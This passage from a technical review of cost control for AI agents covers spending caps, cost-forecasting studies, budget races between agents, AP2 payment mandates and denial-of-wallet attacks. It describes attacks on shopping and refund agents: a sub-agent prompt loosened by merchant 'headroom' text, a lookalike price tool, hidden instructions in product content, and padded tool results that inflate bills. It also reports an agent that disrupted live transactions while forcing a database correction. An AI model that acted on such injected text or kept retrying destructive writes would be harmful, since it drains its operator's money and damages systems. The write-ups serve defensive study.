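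Images can have the same effect. In one reported case, LangChain, a widely used library, put a picture into the prompt as a string of letters and digits that came to 254,201 tokens, 31 times the limit. If the refund software handled a customer's photo of a cracked kettle this way, each call would cost an extra $0.51 on a model that could accept the prompt.

Shortening the context can also cause errors. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, said the team had decided against shortening long steps because this "would introduce silent errors". The refund agent could make such an error if the software cut off the policy just before the clause on damaged goods.

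When developers can't see costs, every other fault lasts longer. One report on the agent library Pydantic AI describes how the library silently dropped a setting that turns off a model's hidden reasoning. A developer who had used that setting would have no reason to look for reasoning tokens, even though the provider may be charging for them, and might not notice the problem until the bill arrives.

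Some frameworks in the catalogue have no spending limit, some require developers to code one themselves, and some have one that stopped working after an update or that omits the cost of the prompt. Others stop the run abruptly when it reaches a limit. When a user of OpenAI's Agents SDK asked what an agent could do after reaching its turn limit, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." Limits can also be too low. A multi-agent example in Pydantic AI's own documentation fails because it exceeds its own token limit.

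Maintainers often repair these faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan notes that by then at least one user has paid. Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost money. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because users have no reason to file a bug report when a cap works.

### An accounting agent in 2026

Most losses in the catalogue are small, and a single loss of about $2,150 dominates the total. An incident made public in September 2026 cost more than twenty times as much as that loss. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces the account of the incident to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy, Mandiant. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same report for the news site Help Net Security.

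In Churchill's account, a global financial-services company gave an agent read and write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value, an empty field where there should have been data. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

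These figures work out to roughly $3.30 per call and at least four calls per second. A model that rereads a long history rarely answers that fast, so the agent probably made many calls in parallel or used paid services besides the model. A cap that counts only model tokens would miss charges from those services. A $100 cap on all charges would have stopped the run after about 30 calls, or seven seconds at the average rate. It would not have undone any changes the agent had already made to the databases, which need a separate enforcement point.

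### Predicting the cost before the run

A model that could predict a task's cost could turn down a hopeless task or request more money before starting. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight models on 500 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model worked on each bug four times, which also showed how much the cost of the same task varies. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

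People cannot easily predict how many tokens an agent will use either. Experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need to fix each bug were only loosely related to the tokens used. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour.

In the prediction test, the agent could inspect the code and run commands, but it had to estimate how many tokens fixing the bug would take instead of fixing it. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, so the best set of predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation. Every model's estimates were too low, especially for input tokens, which make up most of the bill. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

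The Claude Sonnet models' predictions improved with each version. Bai and colleagues think such estimates could already help flag expensive tasks for approval, even if they are useless as price quotes. Forecasts can also come from outside the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) uses a cheap probe to predict what a new coding task will cost, and finds that a carefully written task description can substantially reduce the cost of some tasks.

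The same experiments suggest that a hard cap loses fewer good answers than its critics fear. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each bug by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Models also used more tokens on bugs that every model failed to fix than on bugs that every model fixed. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. An unusually expensive run is therefore more likely than average to fail. These are averages over coding tasks, though, and some expensive runs succeed.

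### Estimating what is left during a run

An estimate made before the first step cannot use anything the agent learns later. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, therefore asked for a new one at every step. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets
- Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches
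- SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs on which SWE-bench Verified is based
- Warehouse, a supply-chain simulation in which decisions use up money, time and storage space

In the test, the agent first does the task with no budget limit while software records every step and its cost. The software then replays the record to the same model, one step further each time. At each point, the model must either give lower and upper bounds on the remaining cost or answer that the task has become impossible. Because the run is already complete, the true remaining cost R is known, and asking for estimates cannot change how the agent worked.

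On a run that succeeded, an interval scores zero if it misses R. Otherwise it scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / R

or zero if the interval is wider than R. If the refund agent needs another $0.40, the answer "$0.30 to $0.50" scores 0.5 and the answer "$0.10 to $0.30" scores nothing. The second half of the rule keeps a model from scoring well with an interval so wide that it cannot be wrong.

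Most intervals did not contain the true value. The best result was Gemini's in the warehouse environment, where 50.2% did. On software bugs, the share ranged from 6.5% for Qwen to 44.3% for GPT-5.2. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the intervals that missed were more often too low than too high. Success at the task correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates, at about 0.35.

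The models also detected failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the software had stopped each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The last column shows how often a model gave that answer during a run that succeeded.

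| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |

Early stopping saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are surprisingly large given how late the alarms come. One likely reason is that the rule stops a run at the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed that answer a step later. The savings came mainly from the warehouse and the software bugs, and were close to zero on Search-R1, where runs are short. Even with GPT-5.2, 91 of the 215 failed runs continued to the end.

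The saving also excludes the cost of asking. In the refund example with the long attachment, one extra question would mean rereading 67,500 tokens. Without caching, that costs $0.135, almost as much as an ordinary call. With the history cached, it costs a small fraction of that, so the shop should ask at every step only if caching works.

Whether early stopping saves money depends on how much a failed run costs compared with a lost success. Suppose the shop has 3,000 cases a month, and 300 of them fail after spending $0.90 each. If the benchmark figures carried over, early stopping would save between $76 and $173 a month but send employees 48 to 126 additional cases that the agent would have solved. That saves at most $3.60 per additional case, which probably doesn't cover the employee's time. Early stopping would be worthwhile for a company whose coding agent spends $50 on a failed run.

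Training helps with part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples from Sokoban. Its accuracy in judging whether the task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training by trial and error, 47% of its predicted cost intervals contained the true cost. Training with wide target intervals raised that share above 90%, but the midpoint was then typically off by 170%. Models trained on one environment and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score.

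For the warehouse, a simple baseline formula multiplies the average cost per step so far by the number of steps left. It often predicted cumulative cost about as well as the models did, but the models were better at predicting storage space. The formula works for the warehouse because every run has exactly 12 turns, whereas a refund case has no fixed length. All five models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

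### Planning under a budget

An agent that forecasts costs poorly might still stay within a budget if it could see the prices and a running total. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark for online tool use. Each task had a budget of 50 units and 20 available tools, with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call.

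Without price information, GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 65.5% of tasks. When given the prices and its spending so far, it still did so in 32.8%, mostly through repeated retries and fruitless exploration. GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, exceeded the budget in 12.4% of tasks with the same information. The average cost for GPT-4.1 mini was 43.4 units, below the limit of 50, so an operator who looked only at averages would not have noticed that about a third of tasks exceeded it.

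Liu and colleagues built a planner called INTENT that checks each tool call before it happens. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. A second model, trained on records of earlier tool use, simulates the rest of the task on the assumption that every call gives the agent what it wants. This reveals the agent's current plan.
3. For each planned call k, the planner estimates the probability ρₖ that the call will really succeed. If the agent retries until it does, it needs 1/ρₖ attempts on average, so a call with price cₖ has an expected cost of cₖ/ρₖ.
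4. The planner allows the proposed call if its own price fits the remaining budget B and if γ · Σ cₖ/ρₖ ≤ B. The operator sets γ, and a value below 1 allows more risk.
5. If the planner refuses, it shows the agent the projected steps and their chances of success, and the agent makes a new plan.

Suppose the refund agent has $0.35 left and plans two paid lookups. The courier's tracking service costs $0.10 per call and works half the time, and an image check costs $0.15 and works three times out of four. The list prices add up to $0.25, but with retries the expected cost is $0.20 for each lookup, or $0.40 in total. With γ = 1 the planner therefore rejects the plan, and the agent has to look for a cheaper one while it still has money. With γ = 0.8 the total counts as $0.32, so the planner allows both lookups.

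The table compares three ways of running the agent. A task counts as solved only if the agent also stayed within the budget.

| Method | Over budget, GPT-4.1 mini | Solved, GPT-4.1 mini | Over budget, GPT-5 nano | Solved, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and running total in the prompt | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Best earlier method with a hard block | 0% | 53.0% | 0% | 57.7% |
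| INTENT | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Every method that blocked unaffordable calls, including quite crude ones, kept all tasks within budget. INTENT did so because of the first condition in step 4, which compares one known price with the money left. Its forecast increased the share of tasks solved, by about 11 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and 18 for GPT-5 nano over the best earlier method.

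These budgets cover only the tools, so they leave out the cost of running the planner. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent with prices in its prompt. The extra tokens hardly matter for an analyst who buys expensive market data, but this kind of planning could cost more than it saves for the refund agent, whose budget goes mostly on tokens.

### Using estimates under a hard cap

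To enforce a hard cap, the software needs only an upper bound on the cost of the next call. An agent that keeps to a budget by its own judgement has to predict the cost of all its remaining calls, including how it will react to tool results it has not yet seen. The experiments show that agents usually underestimate this cost, so an agent that relied on its own estimate would tend to start work it could not afford to finish. The estimate is also likely to be worst when the shop needs it most, because an agent stuck in a loop typically still expects its next attempt to work.

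Forecasts can still help the agent below the cap, by letting it choose cheaper tools or give up on a hopeless case sooner. For safety, an estimate should be able to reduce spending but never increase it. If the refund agent reports that it needs $0.30 beyond its limit, an employee or a fixed rule should determine whether it gets the money. If it reports that the case is impossible, the software can go straight to the handoff.

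In the earlier example with a reserve for the handoff, the agent made five calls for $0.75 and wrote its note for $0.15, for a total of $0.90. If it recognises after the third call that it can't finish, the case costs $0.60 and the employee gets it two calls sooner. If it fails to recognise this, the case still costs $0.90.

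## Budgets shared between agents, and payments to outsiders

Reserving money before each call protects a budget that one agent uses, but a refund may involve several agents. A coordinating agent might ask one agent to examine the customer's photos and another to check the delivery record, with both charging their calls to the same $1.00 budget. Handing over part of a task with part of its budget is called delegation. It can lead to a fault that cannot occur when a single agent works one step at a time.

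Suppose a case has $0.20 left and two agents are each about to make a call that costs $0.15. Both read the balance, find that it covers the call, and send it. The case has now spent $0.30, which is $0.10 over budget, although each agent checked first. This is a race condition, in which the second agent reads the old balance after the first agent's check but before the deduction. With model calls, that gap can last several seconds if the software deducts the cost only when the response arrives.

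### Four ways to close the gap

The simplest fix is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time run a given piece of code. Holding the lock from reading the balance until recording the cost prevents the race. But the second agent then has to wait for the first one's model call to finish, so the two no longer work in parallel.

An atomic reservation avoids the wait. The software checks the balance and deducts the call's highest possible cost in one indivisible step, then makes the call without holding the lock. With $0.18 reserved per call, the first agent's reservation leaves $0.02, so the gate blocks the second agent's call. Agents on different machines can do the same through a shared database that subtracts the amount only if enough is left.

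The coordinator can also split the budget in advance. Each agent gets $0.10 and never reads the other's balance, so the two can't race for the same money. In this example, though, neither agent can afford a reservation of $0.18, so the whole $0.20 goes unspent.

The fourth remedy, used in Khan's Rust library, catches misuse of budgets before the program runs. A budget is an object that only one part of the program can hold. Spending from it or splitting it uses up the old object and produces new ones. If a developer writes code that copies a budget or gives the same one to two agents, the compiler rejects the program. The dollar cap itself still depends on arithmetic at run time.

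Khan compared these remedies in an experiment about a "forgetful operator", a developer who leaves out the lock. Three agents shared a budget, and each tried to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. A call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, so three calls cost 69. The protected versions reserved 31 thousandths of a cent for each call.

| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
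|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version spent so little because its prompt was much shorter. The runs were again at temperature zero, so the experiment shows how the race can happen but not how often it happens in practice. The unprotected version exceeded the cap only when the cap was below 69, so a developer who tested it with a generous cap would not have seen the problem.

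In the other rows, safety reduced the amount of work done. The lock admitted only one call because two reservations of 31 exceeded the cap of 60, though the two calls themselves would have fitted under it. The split gave each agent 20 units, less than a single reservation, so no agent did any work.

The Python and Rust versions with locks were equally safe, so Rust's advantage is that the developer can't forget the protection. Khan rewrote the unprotected program in Rust three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. Few teams can use this, because none of the frameworks in Khan's incident catalogue is written in Rust. A Python team can come close by putting the check and the deduction into one function and giving agents no other way to spend. Rust also can't protect a budget sent to another machine, because the budget travels as ordinary data, which any program can copy.

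### Allotments that add up

When agents delegate to further agents, the shares have to add up at every level. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, attach to each agent a contract that lists what it may consume and when it must stop. If an agent with budget B gives budgets b₁, b₂ and so on to its children, the rule is

Σ bᵢ ≤ B

The same rule applies when a child delegates in turn, so no chain of delegation can hand out more than the original amount. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% for unexpected costs and returning a finished agent's unused budget to a common pool. They cite a case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. The system had no budget, and the loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000.

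In the delegation test, three agents (a researcher, an analyser and a reporter) worked in turn on 50 topics. They shared at most 100,000 tokens, and the researcher was limited to six web searches. The same agents also worked without limits for comparison. The allotments obeyed the rule in all 50 trials, which was almost certain to happen because the software enforces the rule when it hands out the budgets.

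In one trial, an agent with an allotment of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor checks consumption only between actions, so it cannot stop a single large call partway through. The excess of 16,000 tokens is more than a 15% reserve on a 100,000-token budget would cover. If the other two agents had used their full shares, the total could have exceeded the budget too. Reserving tokens before each call would address this.

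The contracts also reduced the variance in report quality by a factor of 26.7, but most of that difference comes from one very bad run without a contract. Excluding that run lowers the factor to 1.4.

### When the reply to a payment gets lost

Allotments can add up correctly at every step and still permit too many payments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show this with an example in which a coordinator is allowed two payments and gives agents A and B one each.

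| Event | A may still make | B may still make | Payments that really happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost | 0 | 0 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| The coordinator stops waiting, takes back A's unit and gives it to B | 0 | 1 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| B pays again | 0 | 0 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| A's payment completes | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three payments go out, even though the two middle columns never add up to more than two. When the coordinator times out, it cannot tell whether a payment failed or its confirmation is late. A longer timeout makes this mistake less common but does not rule it out.

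Payment services often let the sender attach an idempotency key, an identifier that makes the service carry out a repeated request only once. This would stop A from paying twice, but it doesn't block the second payment, from B, which is a different request with its own key. Reversing the extra payment afterwards doesn't repair the budget either, because the money has already left and the reversal can fail.

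Zhu and Wang's repair keeps the money tied up until someone knows what happened:

1. Every unit of budget has exactly one owner. Delegation moves it out of the parent's account and into the child's. Zhu and Wang call such a unit an exclusive credit.
2. Before a payment, the ledger reserves money for that payment alone. The reservation names the payee, the details and the highest possible charge, and carries a key that stays the same through every retry.
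3. Just before sending the request, the ledger marks the money as possibly spent.
4. A gateway in front of the payment service accepts each key once. It rejects a request that reuses a key with different details.
5. A timeout triggers a query to the gateway but returns no money. If the gateway supplies a signed receipt, the ledger deducts the actual charge and releases the rest. If it supplies signed proof that it never accepted the payment and never will, the ledger releases everything.
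6. The ledger applies only one final outcome to each payment, so a second copy of a receipt changes nothing.

If the software crashes between steps 3 and 4, it can lock up money for a payment that never went out. If the steps were reversed, a crash could instead let a payment go out that no reservation covers. The words "never will" in step 5 also need support, because A's request might still be travelling through the network. The gateway therefore blocks all new requests from A's old allotment before it certifies that the payment did not happen.

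At every moment, the ledger satisfies

issued = available + in transit + reserved + possibly spent + spent + written off

where "in transit" covers budget on its way from one agent to another. In the example, after the timeout, one unit counts as spent and the other as possibly spent. Nothing is available, so B's second payment fails. If the query shows that A's payment never happened, A's unit becomes available again.

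If the gateway never returns a definite result, the money stays locked or an administrator permanently writes it off. When a model call fails, Khan's scheme immediately writes off the full reservation, which is reasonable for $0.18. For a $64 refund, the shop still has to find out whether the payment went through, because the customer will ask where the money is.

The same ledger also prevents a subtler error, counting the same money twice when agents' results are combined. Suppose two agents send their results to a third and each reports $0.30 left. If both figures refer to the same $0.30, adding them gives $0.60 when only $0.30 remains. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, an agent can combine budgets only if they have no units in common, and combining them uses up the originals.

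### Agents that cannot reach each other

These rules often require agents to consult a shared record, which they can't do when the network between them fails. Zhu and Wang prove that this limit is unavoidable for money that nobody has allotted yet.

Suppose agents A and B share a budget with enough left for one payment, they lose contact, and each must still be able to approve a payment without waiting to reconnect. If only one agent receives a request, it has to approve it. If both receive requests, each has the same information it would have if it were the only one, so both approve and together they exceed the budget. Having the agents choose at random cannot guarantee that they stay within the budget, because both could still approve.

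The solution is to divide the budget between the agents before the connection fails. Each agent can then safely keep spending its own share, but it has to stop when that share runs out, even if the other agent has plenty left. Database designers have long used this method, called escrow, for quantities such as stock levels. A shop has little need for it if all its agents use one database, but a company whose agents work in several regions has to choose between leaving some money unused and having agents stop spending when the connection fails.

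The full guarantee rests on nine assumptions, several of which concern systems outside the ledger:

- Agents have no other route to the payment service, such as a stored password.
- The ledger survives crashes and makes each change completely or not at all.
- The gateway accepts each key once, can block old allotments and answers queries about past requests.
- No payment can cost more than its reservation.
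- The gateway never signs both a receipt and a denial for the same payment.

Hidden reasoning tokens can break the fourth assumption for model calls. The third depends on the payment service. If a service issues receipts but may carry out the same request twice, Zhu and Wang allow no refund after an unclear outcome. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger's entries add up but are not proof of what was actually paid.

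They checked the protocol with TLA+, a tool that searches the possible states of a design for violations, and with a two-process prototype that they crashed deliberately. Spending stayed within the budget in every sequence of events they tried, including lost connections and late payments. A version that refunded on timeout failed the checks. They did not test a production system.

### Limits that travel with a payment

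A payment to an outside merchant passes through systems that the buyer does not run, so the buyer's limits must be sent with it. Suppose the shop has no kettles left and lets its agent buy a replacement from another retailer for up to $70. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, handles such cases with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. Any change to a mandate after signing makes the signature invalid. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google published this version when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards.

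Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Both can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, while a closed one authorises a single finished order. For the kettle, the process would run like this:

1. An employee approves the open mandates on a trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls. The mandates name the agent's own signing key, so no other agent can use them.
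2. The agent picks a kettle, and the retailer signs the order with its price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a digital fingerprint of that order. They are therefore useless for any other order.
4. The retailer checks the checkout mandate. The credential provider, which holds the shop's card or account details, checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential.
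5. The retailer's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this order and takes the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to handle its messages. The agent can propose a payment over the limit, but the credential provider should refuse it.

The specification AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that an open payment mandate can contain:

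| What it limits | How |
|---|---|
| One payment | A maximum amount and, optionally, a minimum |
| Several payments together | A total budget, with a limit on how often the agent may pay |
| Payee | A list of permitted merchants |
| Payment method | A list of permitted cards or accounts |
| Time | An expiry time for the mandate and a window of permitted payment dates |

In the published sample, the user gives the agent one hour to pay a single merchant up to $200, and the agent pays $199. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. The maximum for one payment is in cents, so the full sample writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example on the same page has 100.50 in that field. Software that reads cents as dollars would raise a limit a hundredfold.

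The total budget works only if whoever checks the mandate keeps a running total. AP2 requires the credential provider to add each approved amount to that total. However, two of the provider's servers could read the same total and each approve a payment, which is the race described at the start of this section. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the check and the addition one atomic step.

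AP2 also bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one, so the agent can't treat a lost reply as a refusal. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the protocol treats as a possible attacker, so the parties that check mandates also need to reject reuse. AP2 has no rules yet for passing a mandate from one agent to another, because version 0.2 does not cover delegation between agents.

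A mandate helps only where the seller supports it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for online shopping by agents, and its *AP2 Mandates* describes mandates as an extension that works only if both the business and the buyer's platform declare support. Where the seller doesn't support mandates, the shop can use a card with limits. Some card issuers provide virtual card numbers with a maximum amount, an expiry date and sometimes a single permitted merchant, and decline any payment outside those limits. Unlike a closed mandate, such a card usually isn't linked to a particular order, so its limits don't stop an agent from buying a toaster instead of a kettle at the same price.

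A prepaid wallet is simpler still. The shop loads it with a fixed sum, and the wallet service refuses payments when the money runs out. Khan gives the example of ATXP, which then returns the web's "payment required" error. The balance limits the total loss, but unless the service adds other rules, the agent can pay anyone at any time.

### What security tests found

Tests of AP2 have mostly attacked the steps before the signature. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) list 48 threats to version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*, the most thorough analysis so far, and rate eight as high. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own test system and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight. They rated the threats as if a deployment had no defences of its own, and the ratings do not measure how often attacks succeed against real shops.

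In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A sub-agent of the shopping agent is supposed to raise an alarm if a mandate exceeds the user's limit, but an update to its prompt lets it accept exceptions that the context seems to justify. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the software writes a mandate with a maximum of $80 and no list of permitted merchants. The user sees an explanation of the headroom but no warning, and approves the mandate. The merchant charges $80 for the $50 camera, and all the signatures are valid.

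Every mandate check passes here because the mandate permits $80. Aviv and colleagues would compare the price with the user's limit in fixed code instead of in the prompt, so that text from a merchant could supply a price but not raise the limit. The approval screen would show the exact maximum and state clearly when the mandate allows payment to anyone.

Another attack exploits tools that several companies share. A competitor registers a price tool under a name close to the real one, and some requests go to it by mistake. The fake tool goes unnoticed because it returns correct prices, but it also collects the identifiers of live transactions. It can then use these identifiers to call functions reserved for the credential provider, because the provider checks the channel a call arrives on but not the caller's role. The proposed defence ties each tool name to one server and requires callers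 to sign their requests.

Aviv and colleagues summarise earlier tests of version 0.1, which found that instructions hidden in product content could change an agent's rankings and make it leak user data. Attackers could also reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse, but it cannot defend against hidden instructions because mandates protect the execution of a purchase, not the reasoning that leads to it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which reports attacks on an AP2-style shopping agent, makes this point.

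A correct limit still helps the shop. If its mandate caps spending at $70 and names one retailer, a manipulated agent can lose at most $70, and only to that retailer. It can still buy a kettle with the wrong plug, or one the customer never asked for. The $200 limit on refunds has the same weakness, since it allows a $64 payment to someone with no claim. The shop also needs a daily or monthly limit on refunds, because at 3,000 cases a month, $200 per case permits payouts of up to $600,000.

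## Attacks that run up an agent's bill

A spending mandate limits what a manipulated agent can pay to others. In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker receives no money but harms the shop by making its agent use computing that the task does not need. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as "forced financial exhaustion" for cloud services that charge by use. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, part of a widely used list of security risks, applies the term to language models and describes an attacker who starts a large number of operations. Limiting requests per user helps against that, but a single ordinary request can also run up a bill if the agent's own tools return material that is costly to process.

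### How one tool result is billed many times

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied attacks through a tool that the operator has already approved. Suppose the refund agent looks up deliveries through a courier's tracking service, and an attacker gains control of the service's answers. The attacker cannot change the customer's request, the agent's instructions or the shop's settings, and has no password for the shop's model account. The answers still have the right format and delivery date, but they also contain a lot of useless text. The agent's software adds each answer to the history, and the shop pays for the model to reread it at every later call. A list of approved tools does not stop this attack, because the tracking service is on the list.

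An attacker can raise the bill by lengthening the history, making the model write more, or making the agent take more steps. Extra steps and a longer history compound each other, so the bill grows with the square of the number of steps, as described earlier.

Eight test runs on GPT-5.5, in which the agent had to retrieve a three-page document, showed how padding carries over into later calls. When only the first result contained 400 tokens of padding, each of the next three calls was 404 to 407 tokens longer than in an honest run. When every result contained padding, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. All eight runs produced the correct answer, so a user who saw only the answer would not have noticed the excess. Removing the padding before the next call eliminated it.

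### Why the ratio sounds worse than the bill

The main experiment covered 243 runs on six model families, including ordinary runs for comparison. In the worst attack, the total input over the run was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Zhang and colleagues had list prices for 69 attacked runs and nine ordinary ones. Among these, the most expensive attacked run cost $3.404 and the most expensive ordinary run cost $0.025. The median attacked run cost $0.715, and 51 of the 69 cost more than $0.10.

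The ratio is so high partly because it divides by the first call's input, and the user's task in these tests could be as short as 2 to 10 tokens. Any fairly long run therefore has a high ratio, and in five of the six families even ordinary runs had median ratios of about 24 to 55. If the refund agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and makes 20 calls with 3,000 tokens per tool result, its total input is 305 times the first call's and costs $1.22 without caching. Shortening the first prompt to 100 tokens raises the ratio to 5,720 but lowers the cost to $1.14.

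The most expensive attacked run cost about 136 times as much as the most expensive ordinary one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the ordinary runs had a different task. A single loss of $3.40 hardly matters to a shop, but a compromised tracking service could affect every case. At the attacked runs' average of $0.82, 3,000 cases a month would cost $2,460.

The cost depended heavily on how many turns the agent took. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of turns. Some models often stopped early, which limited the cost, but repeated runs of the same attack varied too much for an operator to rely on this.

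### Shortening the history without losing the facts

The obvious defence is to stop resending old tool results, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues used 144 runs with two model providers to compare keeping every result in full, replacing earlier results with a short marker, and replacing them with a summary of their facts. A fixed program wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model call.

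On tasks where each new result repeated the earlier facts, keeping the full history cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than summarizing or deleting earlier results. On tasks that required facts from earlier results, the agent solved 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other when those results were summarized, but only 2 of 12 with each provider when they were deleted.

The method suited these tasks because they asked for results such as sums, sorted lists and majority votes over structured records, from which a program can easily extract the facts. A courier's record with a date and a delivery status is similarly structured. A customer's letter is harder to summarise by fixed rules, and the summary might omit the sentence that decides the case.

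### Four limits before the next call

A shorter history does not limit how many calls the agent makes or how much it writes. Zhang and colleagues therefore added limits on prompt size, context growth, repeated tool calls and total spending. The agent's software checks them before it sends the history back to the model. They tested three settings:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
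| Prompt size per turn, tokens | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt size per session, tokens | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the last call, tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Total spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

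The run stops if growth exceeds either limit, but the limit on the multiple applies only when growth is more than 2,000 tokens. With a 2,000-token first prompt, a 7,000-token tool result stays within the moderate limit of 10,000 tokens but exceeds the limit on the multiple. The spending limit catches attacks that make the model write long outputs, which may add little to the prompt. Unlike a reservation, it acts only after a call has pushed spending over the limit.

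In the first evaluation, Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded multi-turn attacks, applying the limits to the recorded figures without calling a model. All three settings stopped all 41. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attacks predated the defence and could not adapt to it. The researchers also constructed six sequences designed to stay below the moderate growth limit. Other limits caught all six, and the highest spending was $0.105, just above the $0.10 limit.

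In small live tests, the software intercepted 23 of 25 attacks on running agents before the next model call. A provider's limit on request size had already stopped the other two. In another small live test, which used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the software blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish.

How often these limits stop legitimate runs depends on the kind of work. The moderate growth limit stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, none of which could last more than eight turns. But the moderate limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 runs of legitimate workflows with 8 to 12 steps. When Zhang and colleagues applied that limit only to runs whose context was also growing, it interrupted none of the 60, although the spending limit still stopped seven. The refund agent would also need its own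 settings, because a customer's document that brings the prompt to 67,500 tokens would exceed the moderate limit on prompt size at the first call.

### Where the safeguards are missing

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such limits in public software that provides tools over MCP. They drew 100 code repositories at random from 3,830 and audited the 95 that were still public. Seventeen had at least one of the four kinds of safeguard, but only one limited cost and none had all four.

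These limits may not belong in tool software, though. When Zhang and colleagues reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit, the maintainers replied that the application running the agent should limit how tool results return to the model. This division is reasonable because only the shop's own software has access to both the history and the budget. The audit therefore shows that a shop should not rely on its tools to protect it. It does not show how many agents run without a spending limit, and it could not detect limits that operators set only in their deployments.

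### Longer outputs and more expensive checks

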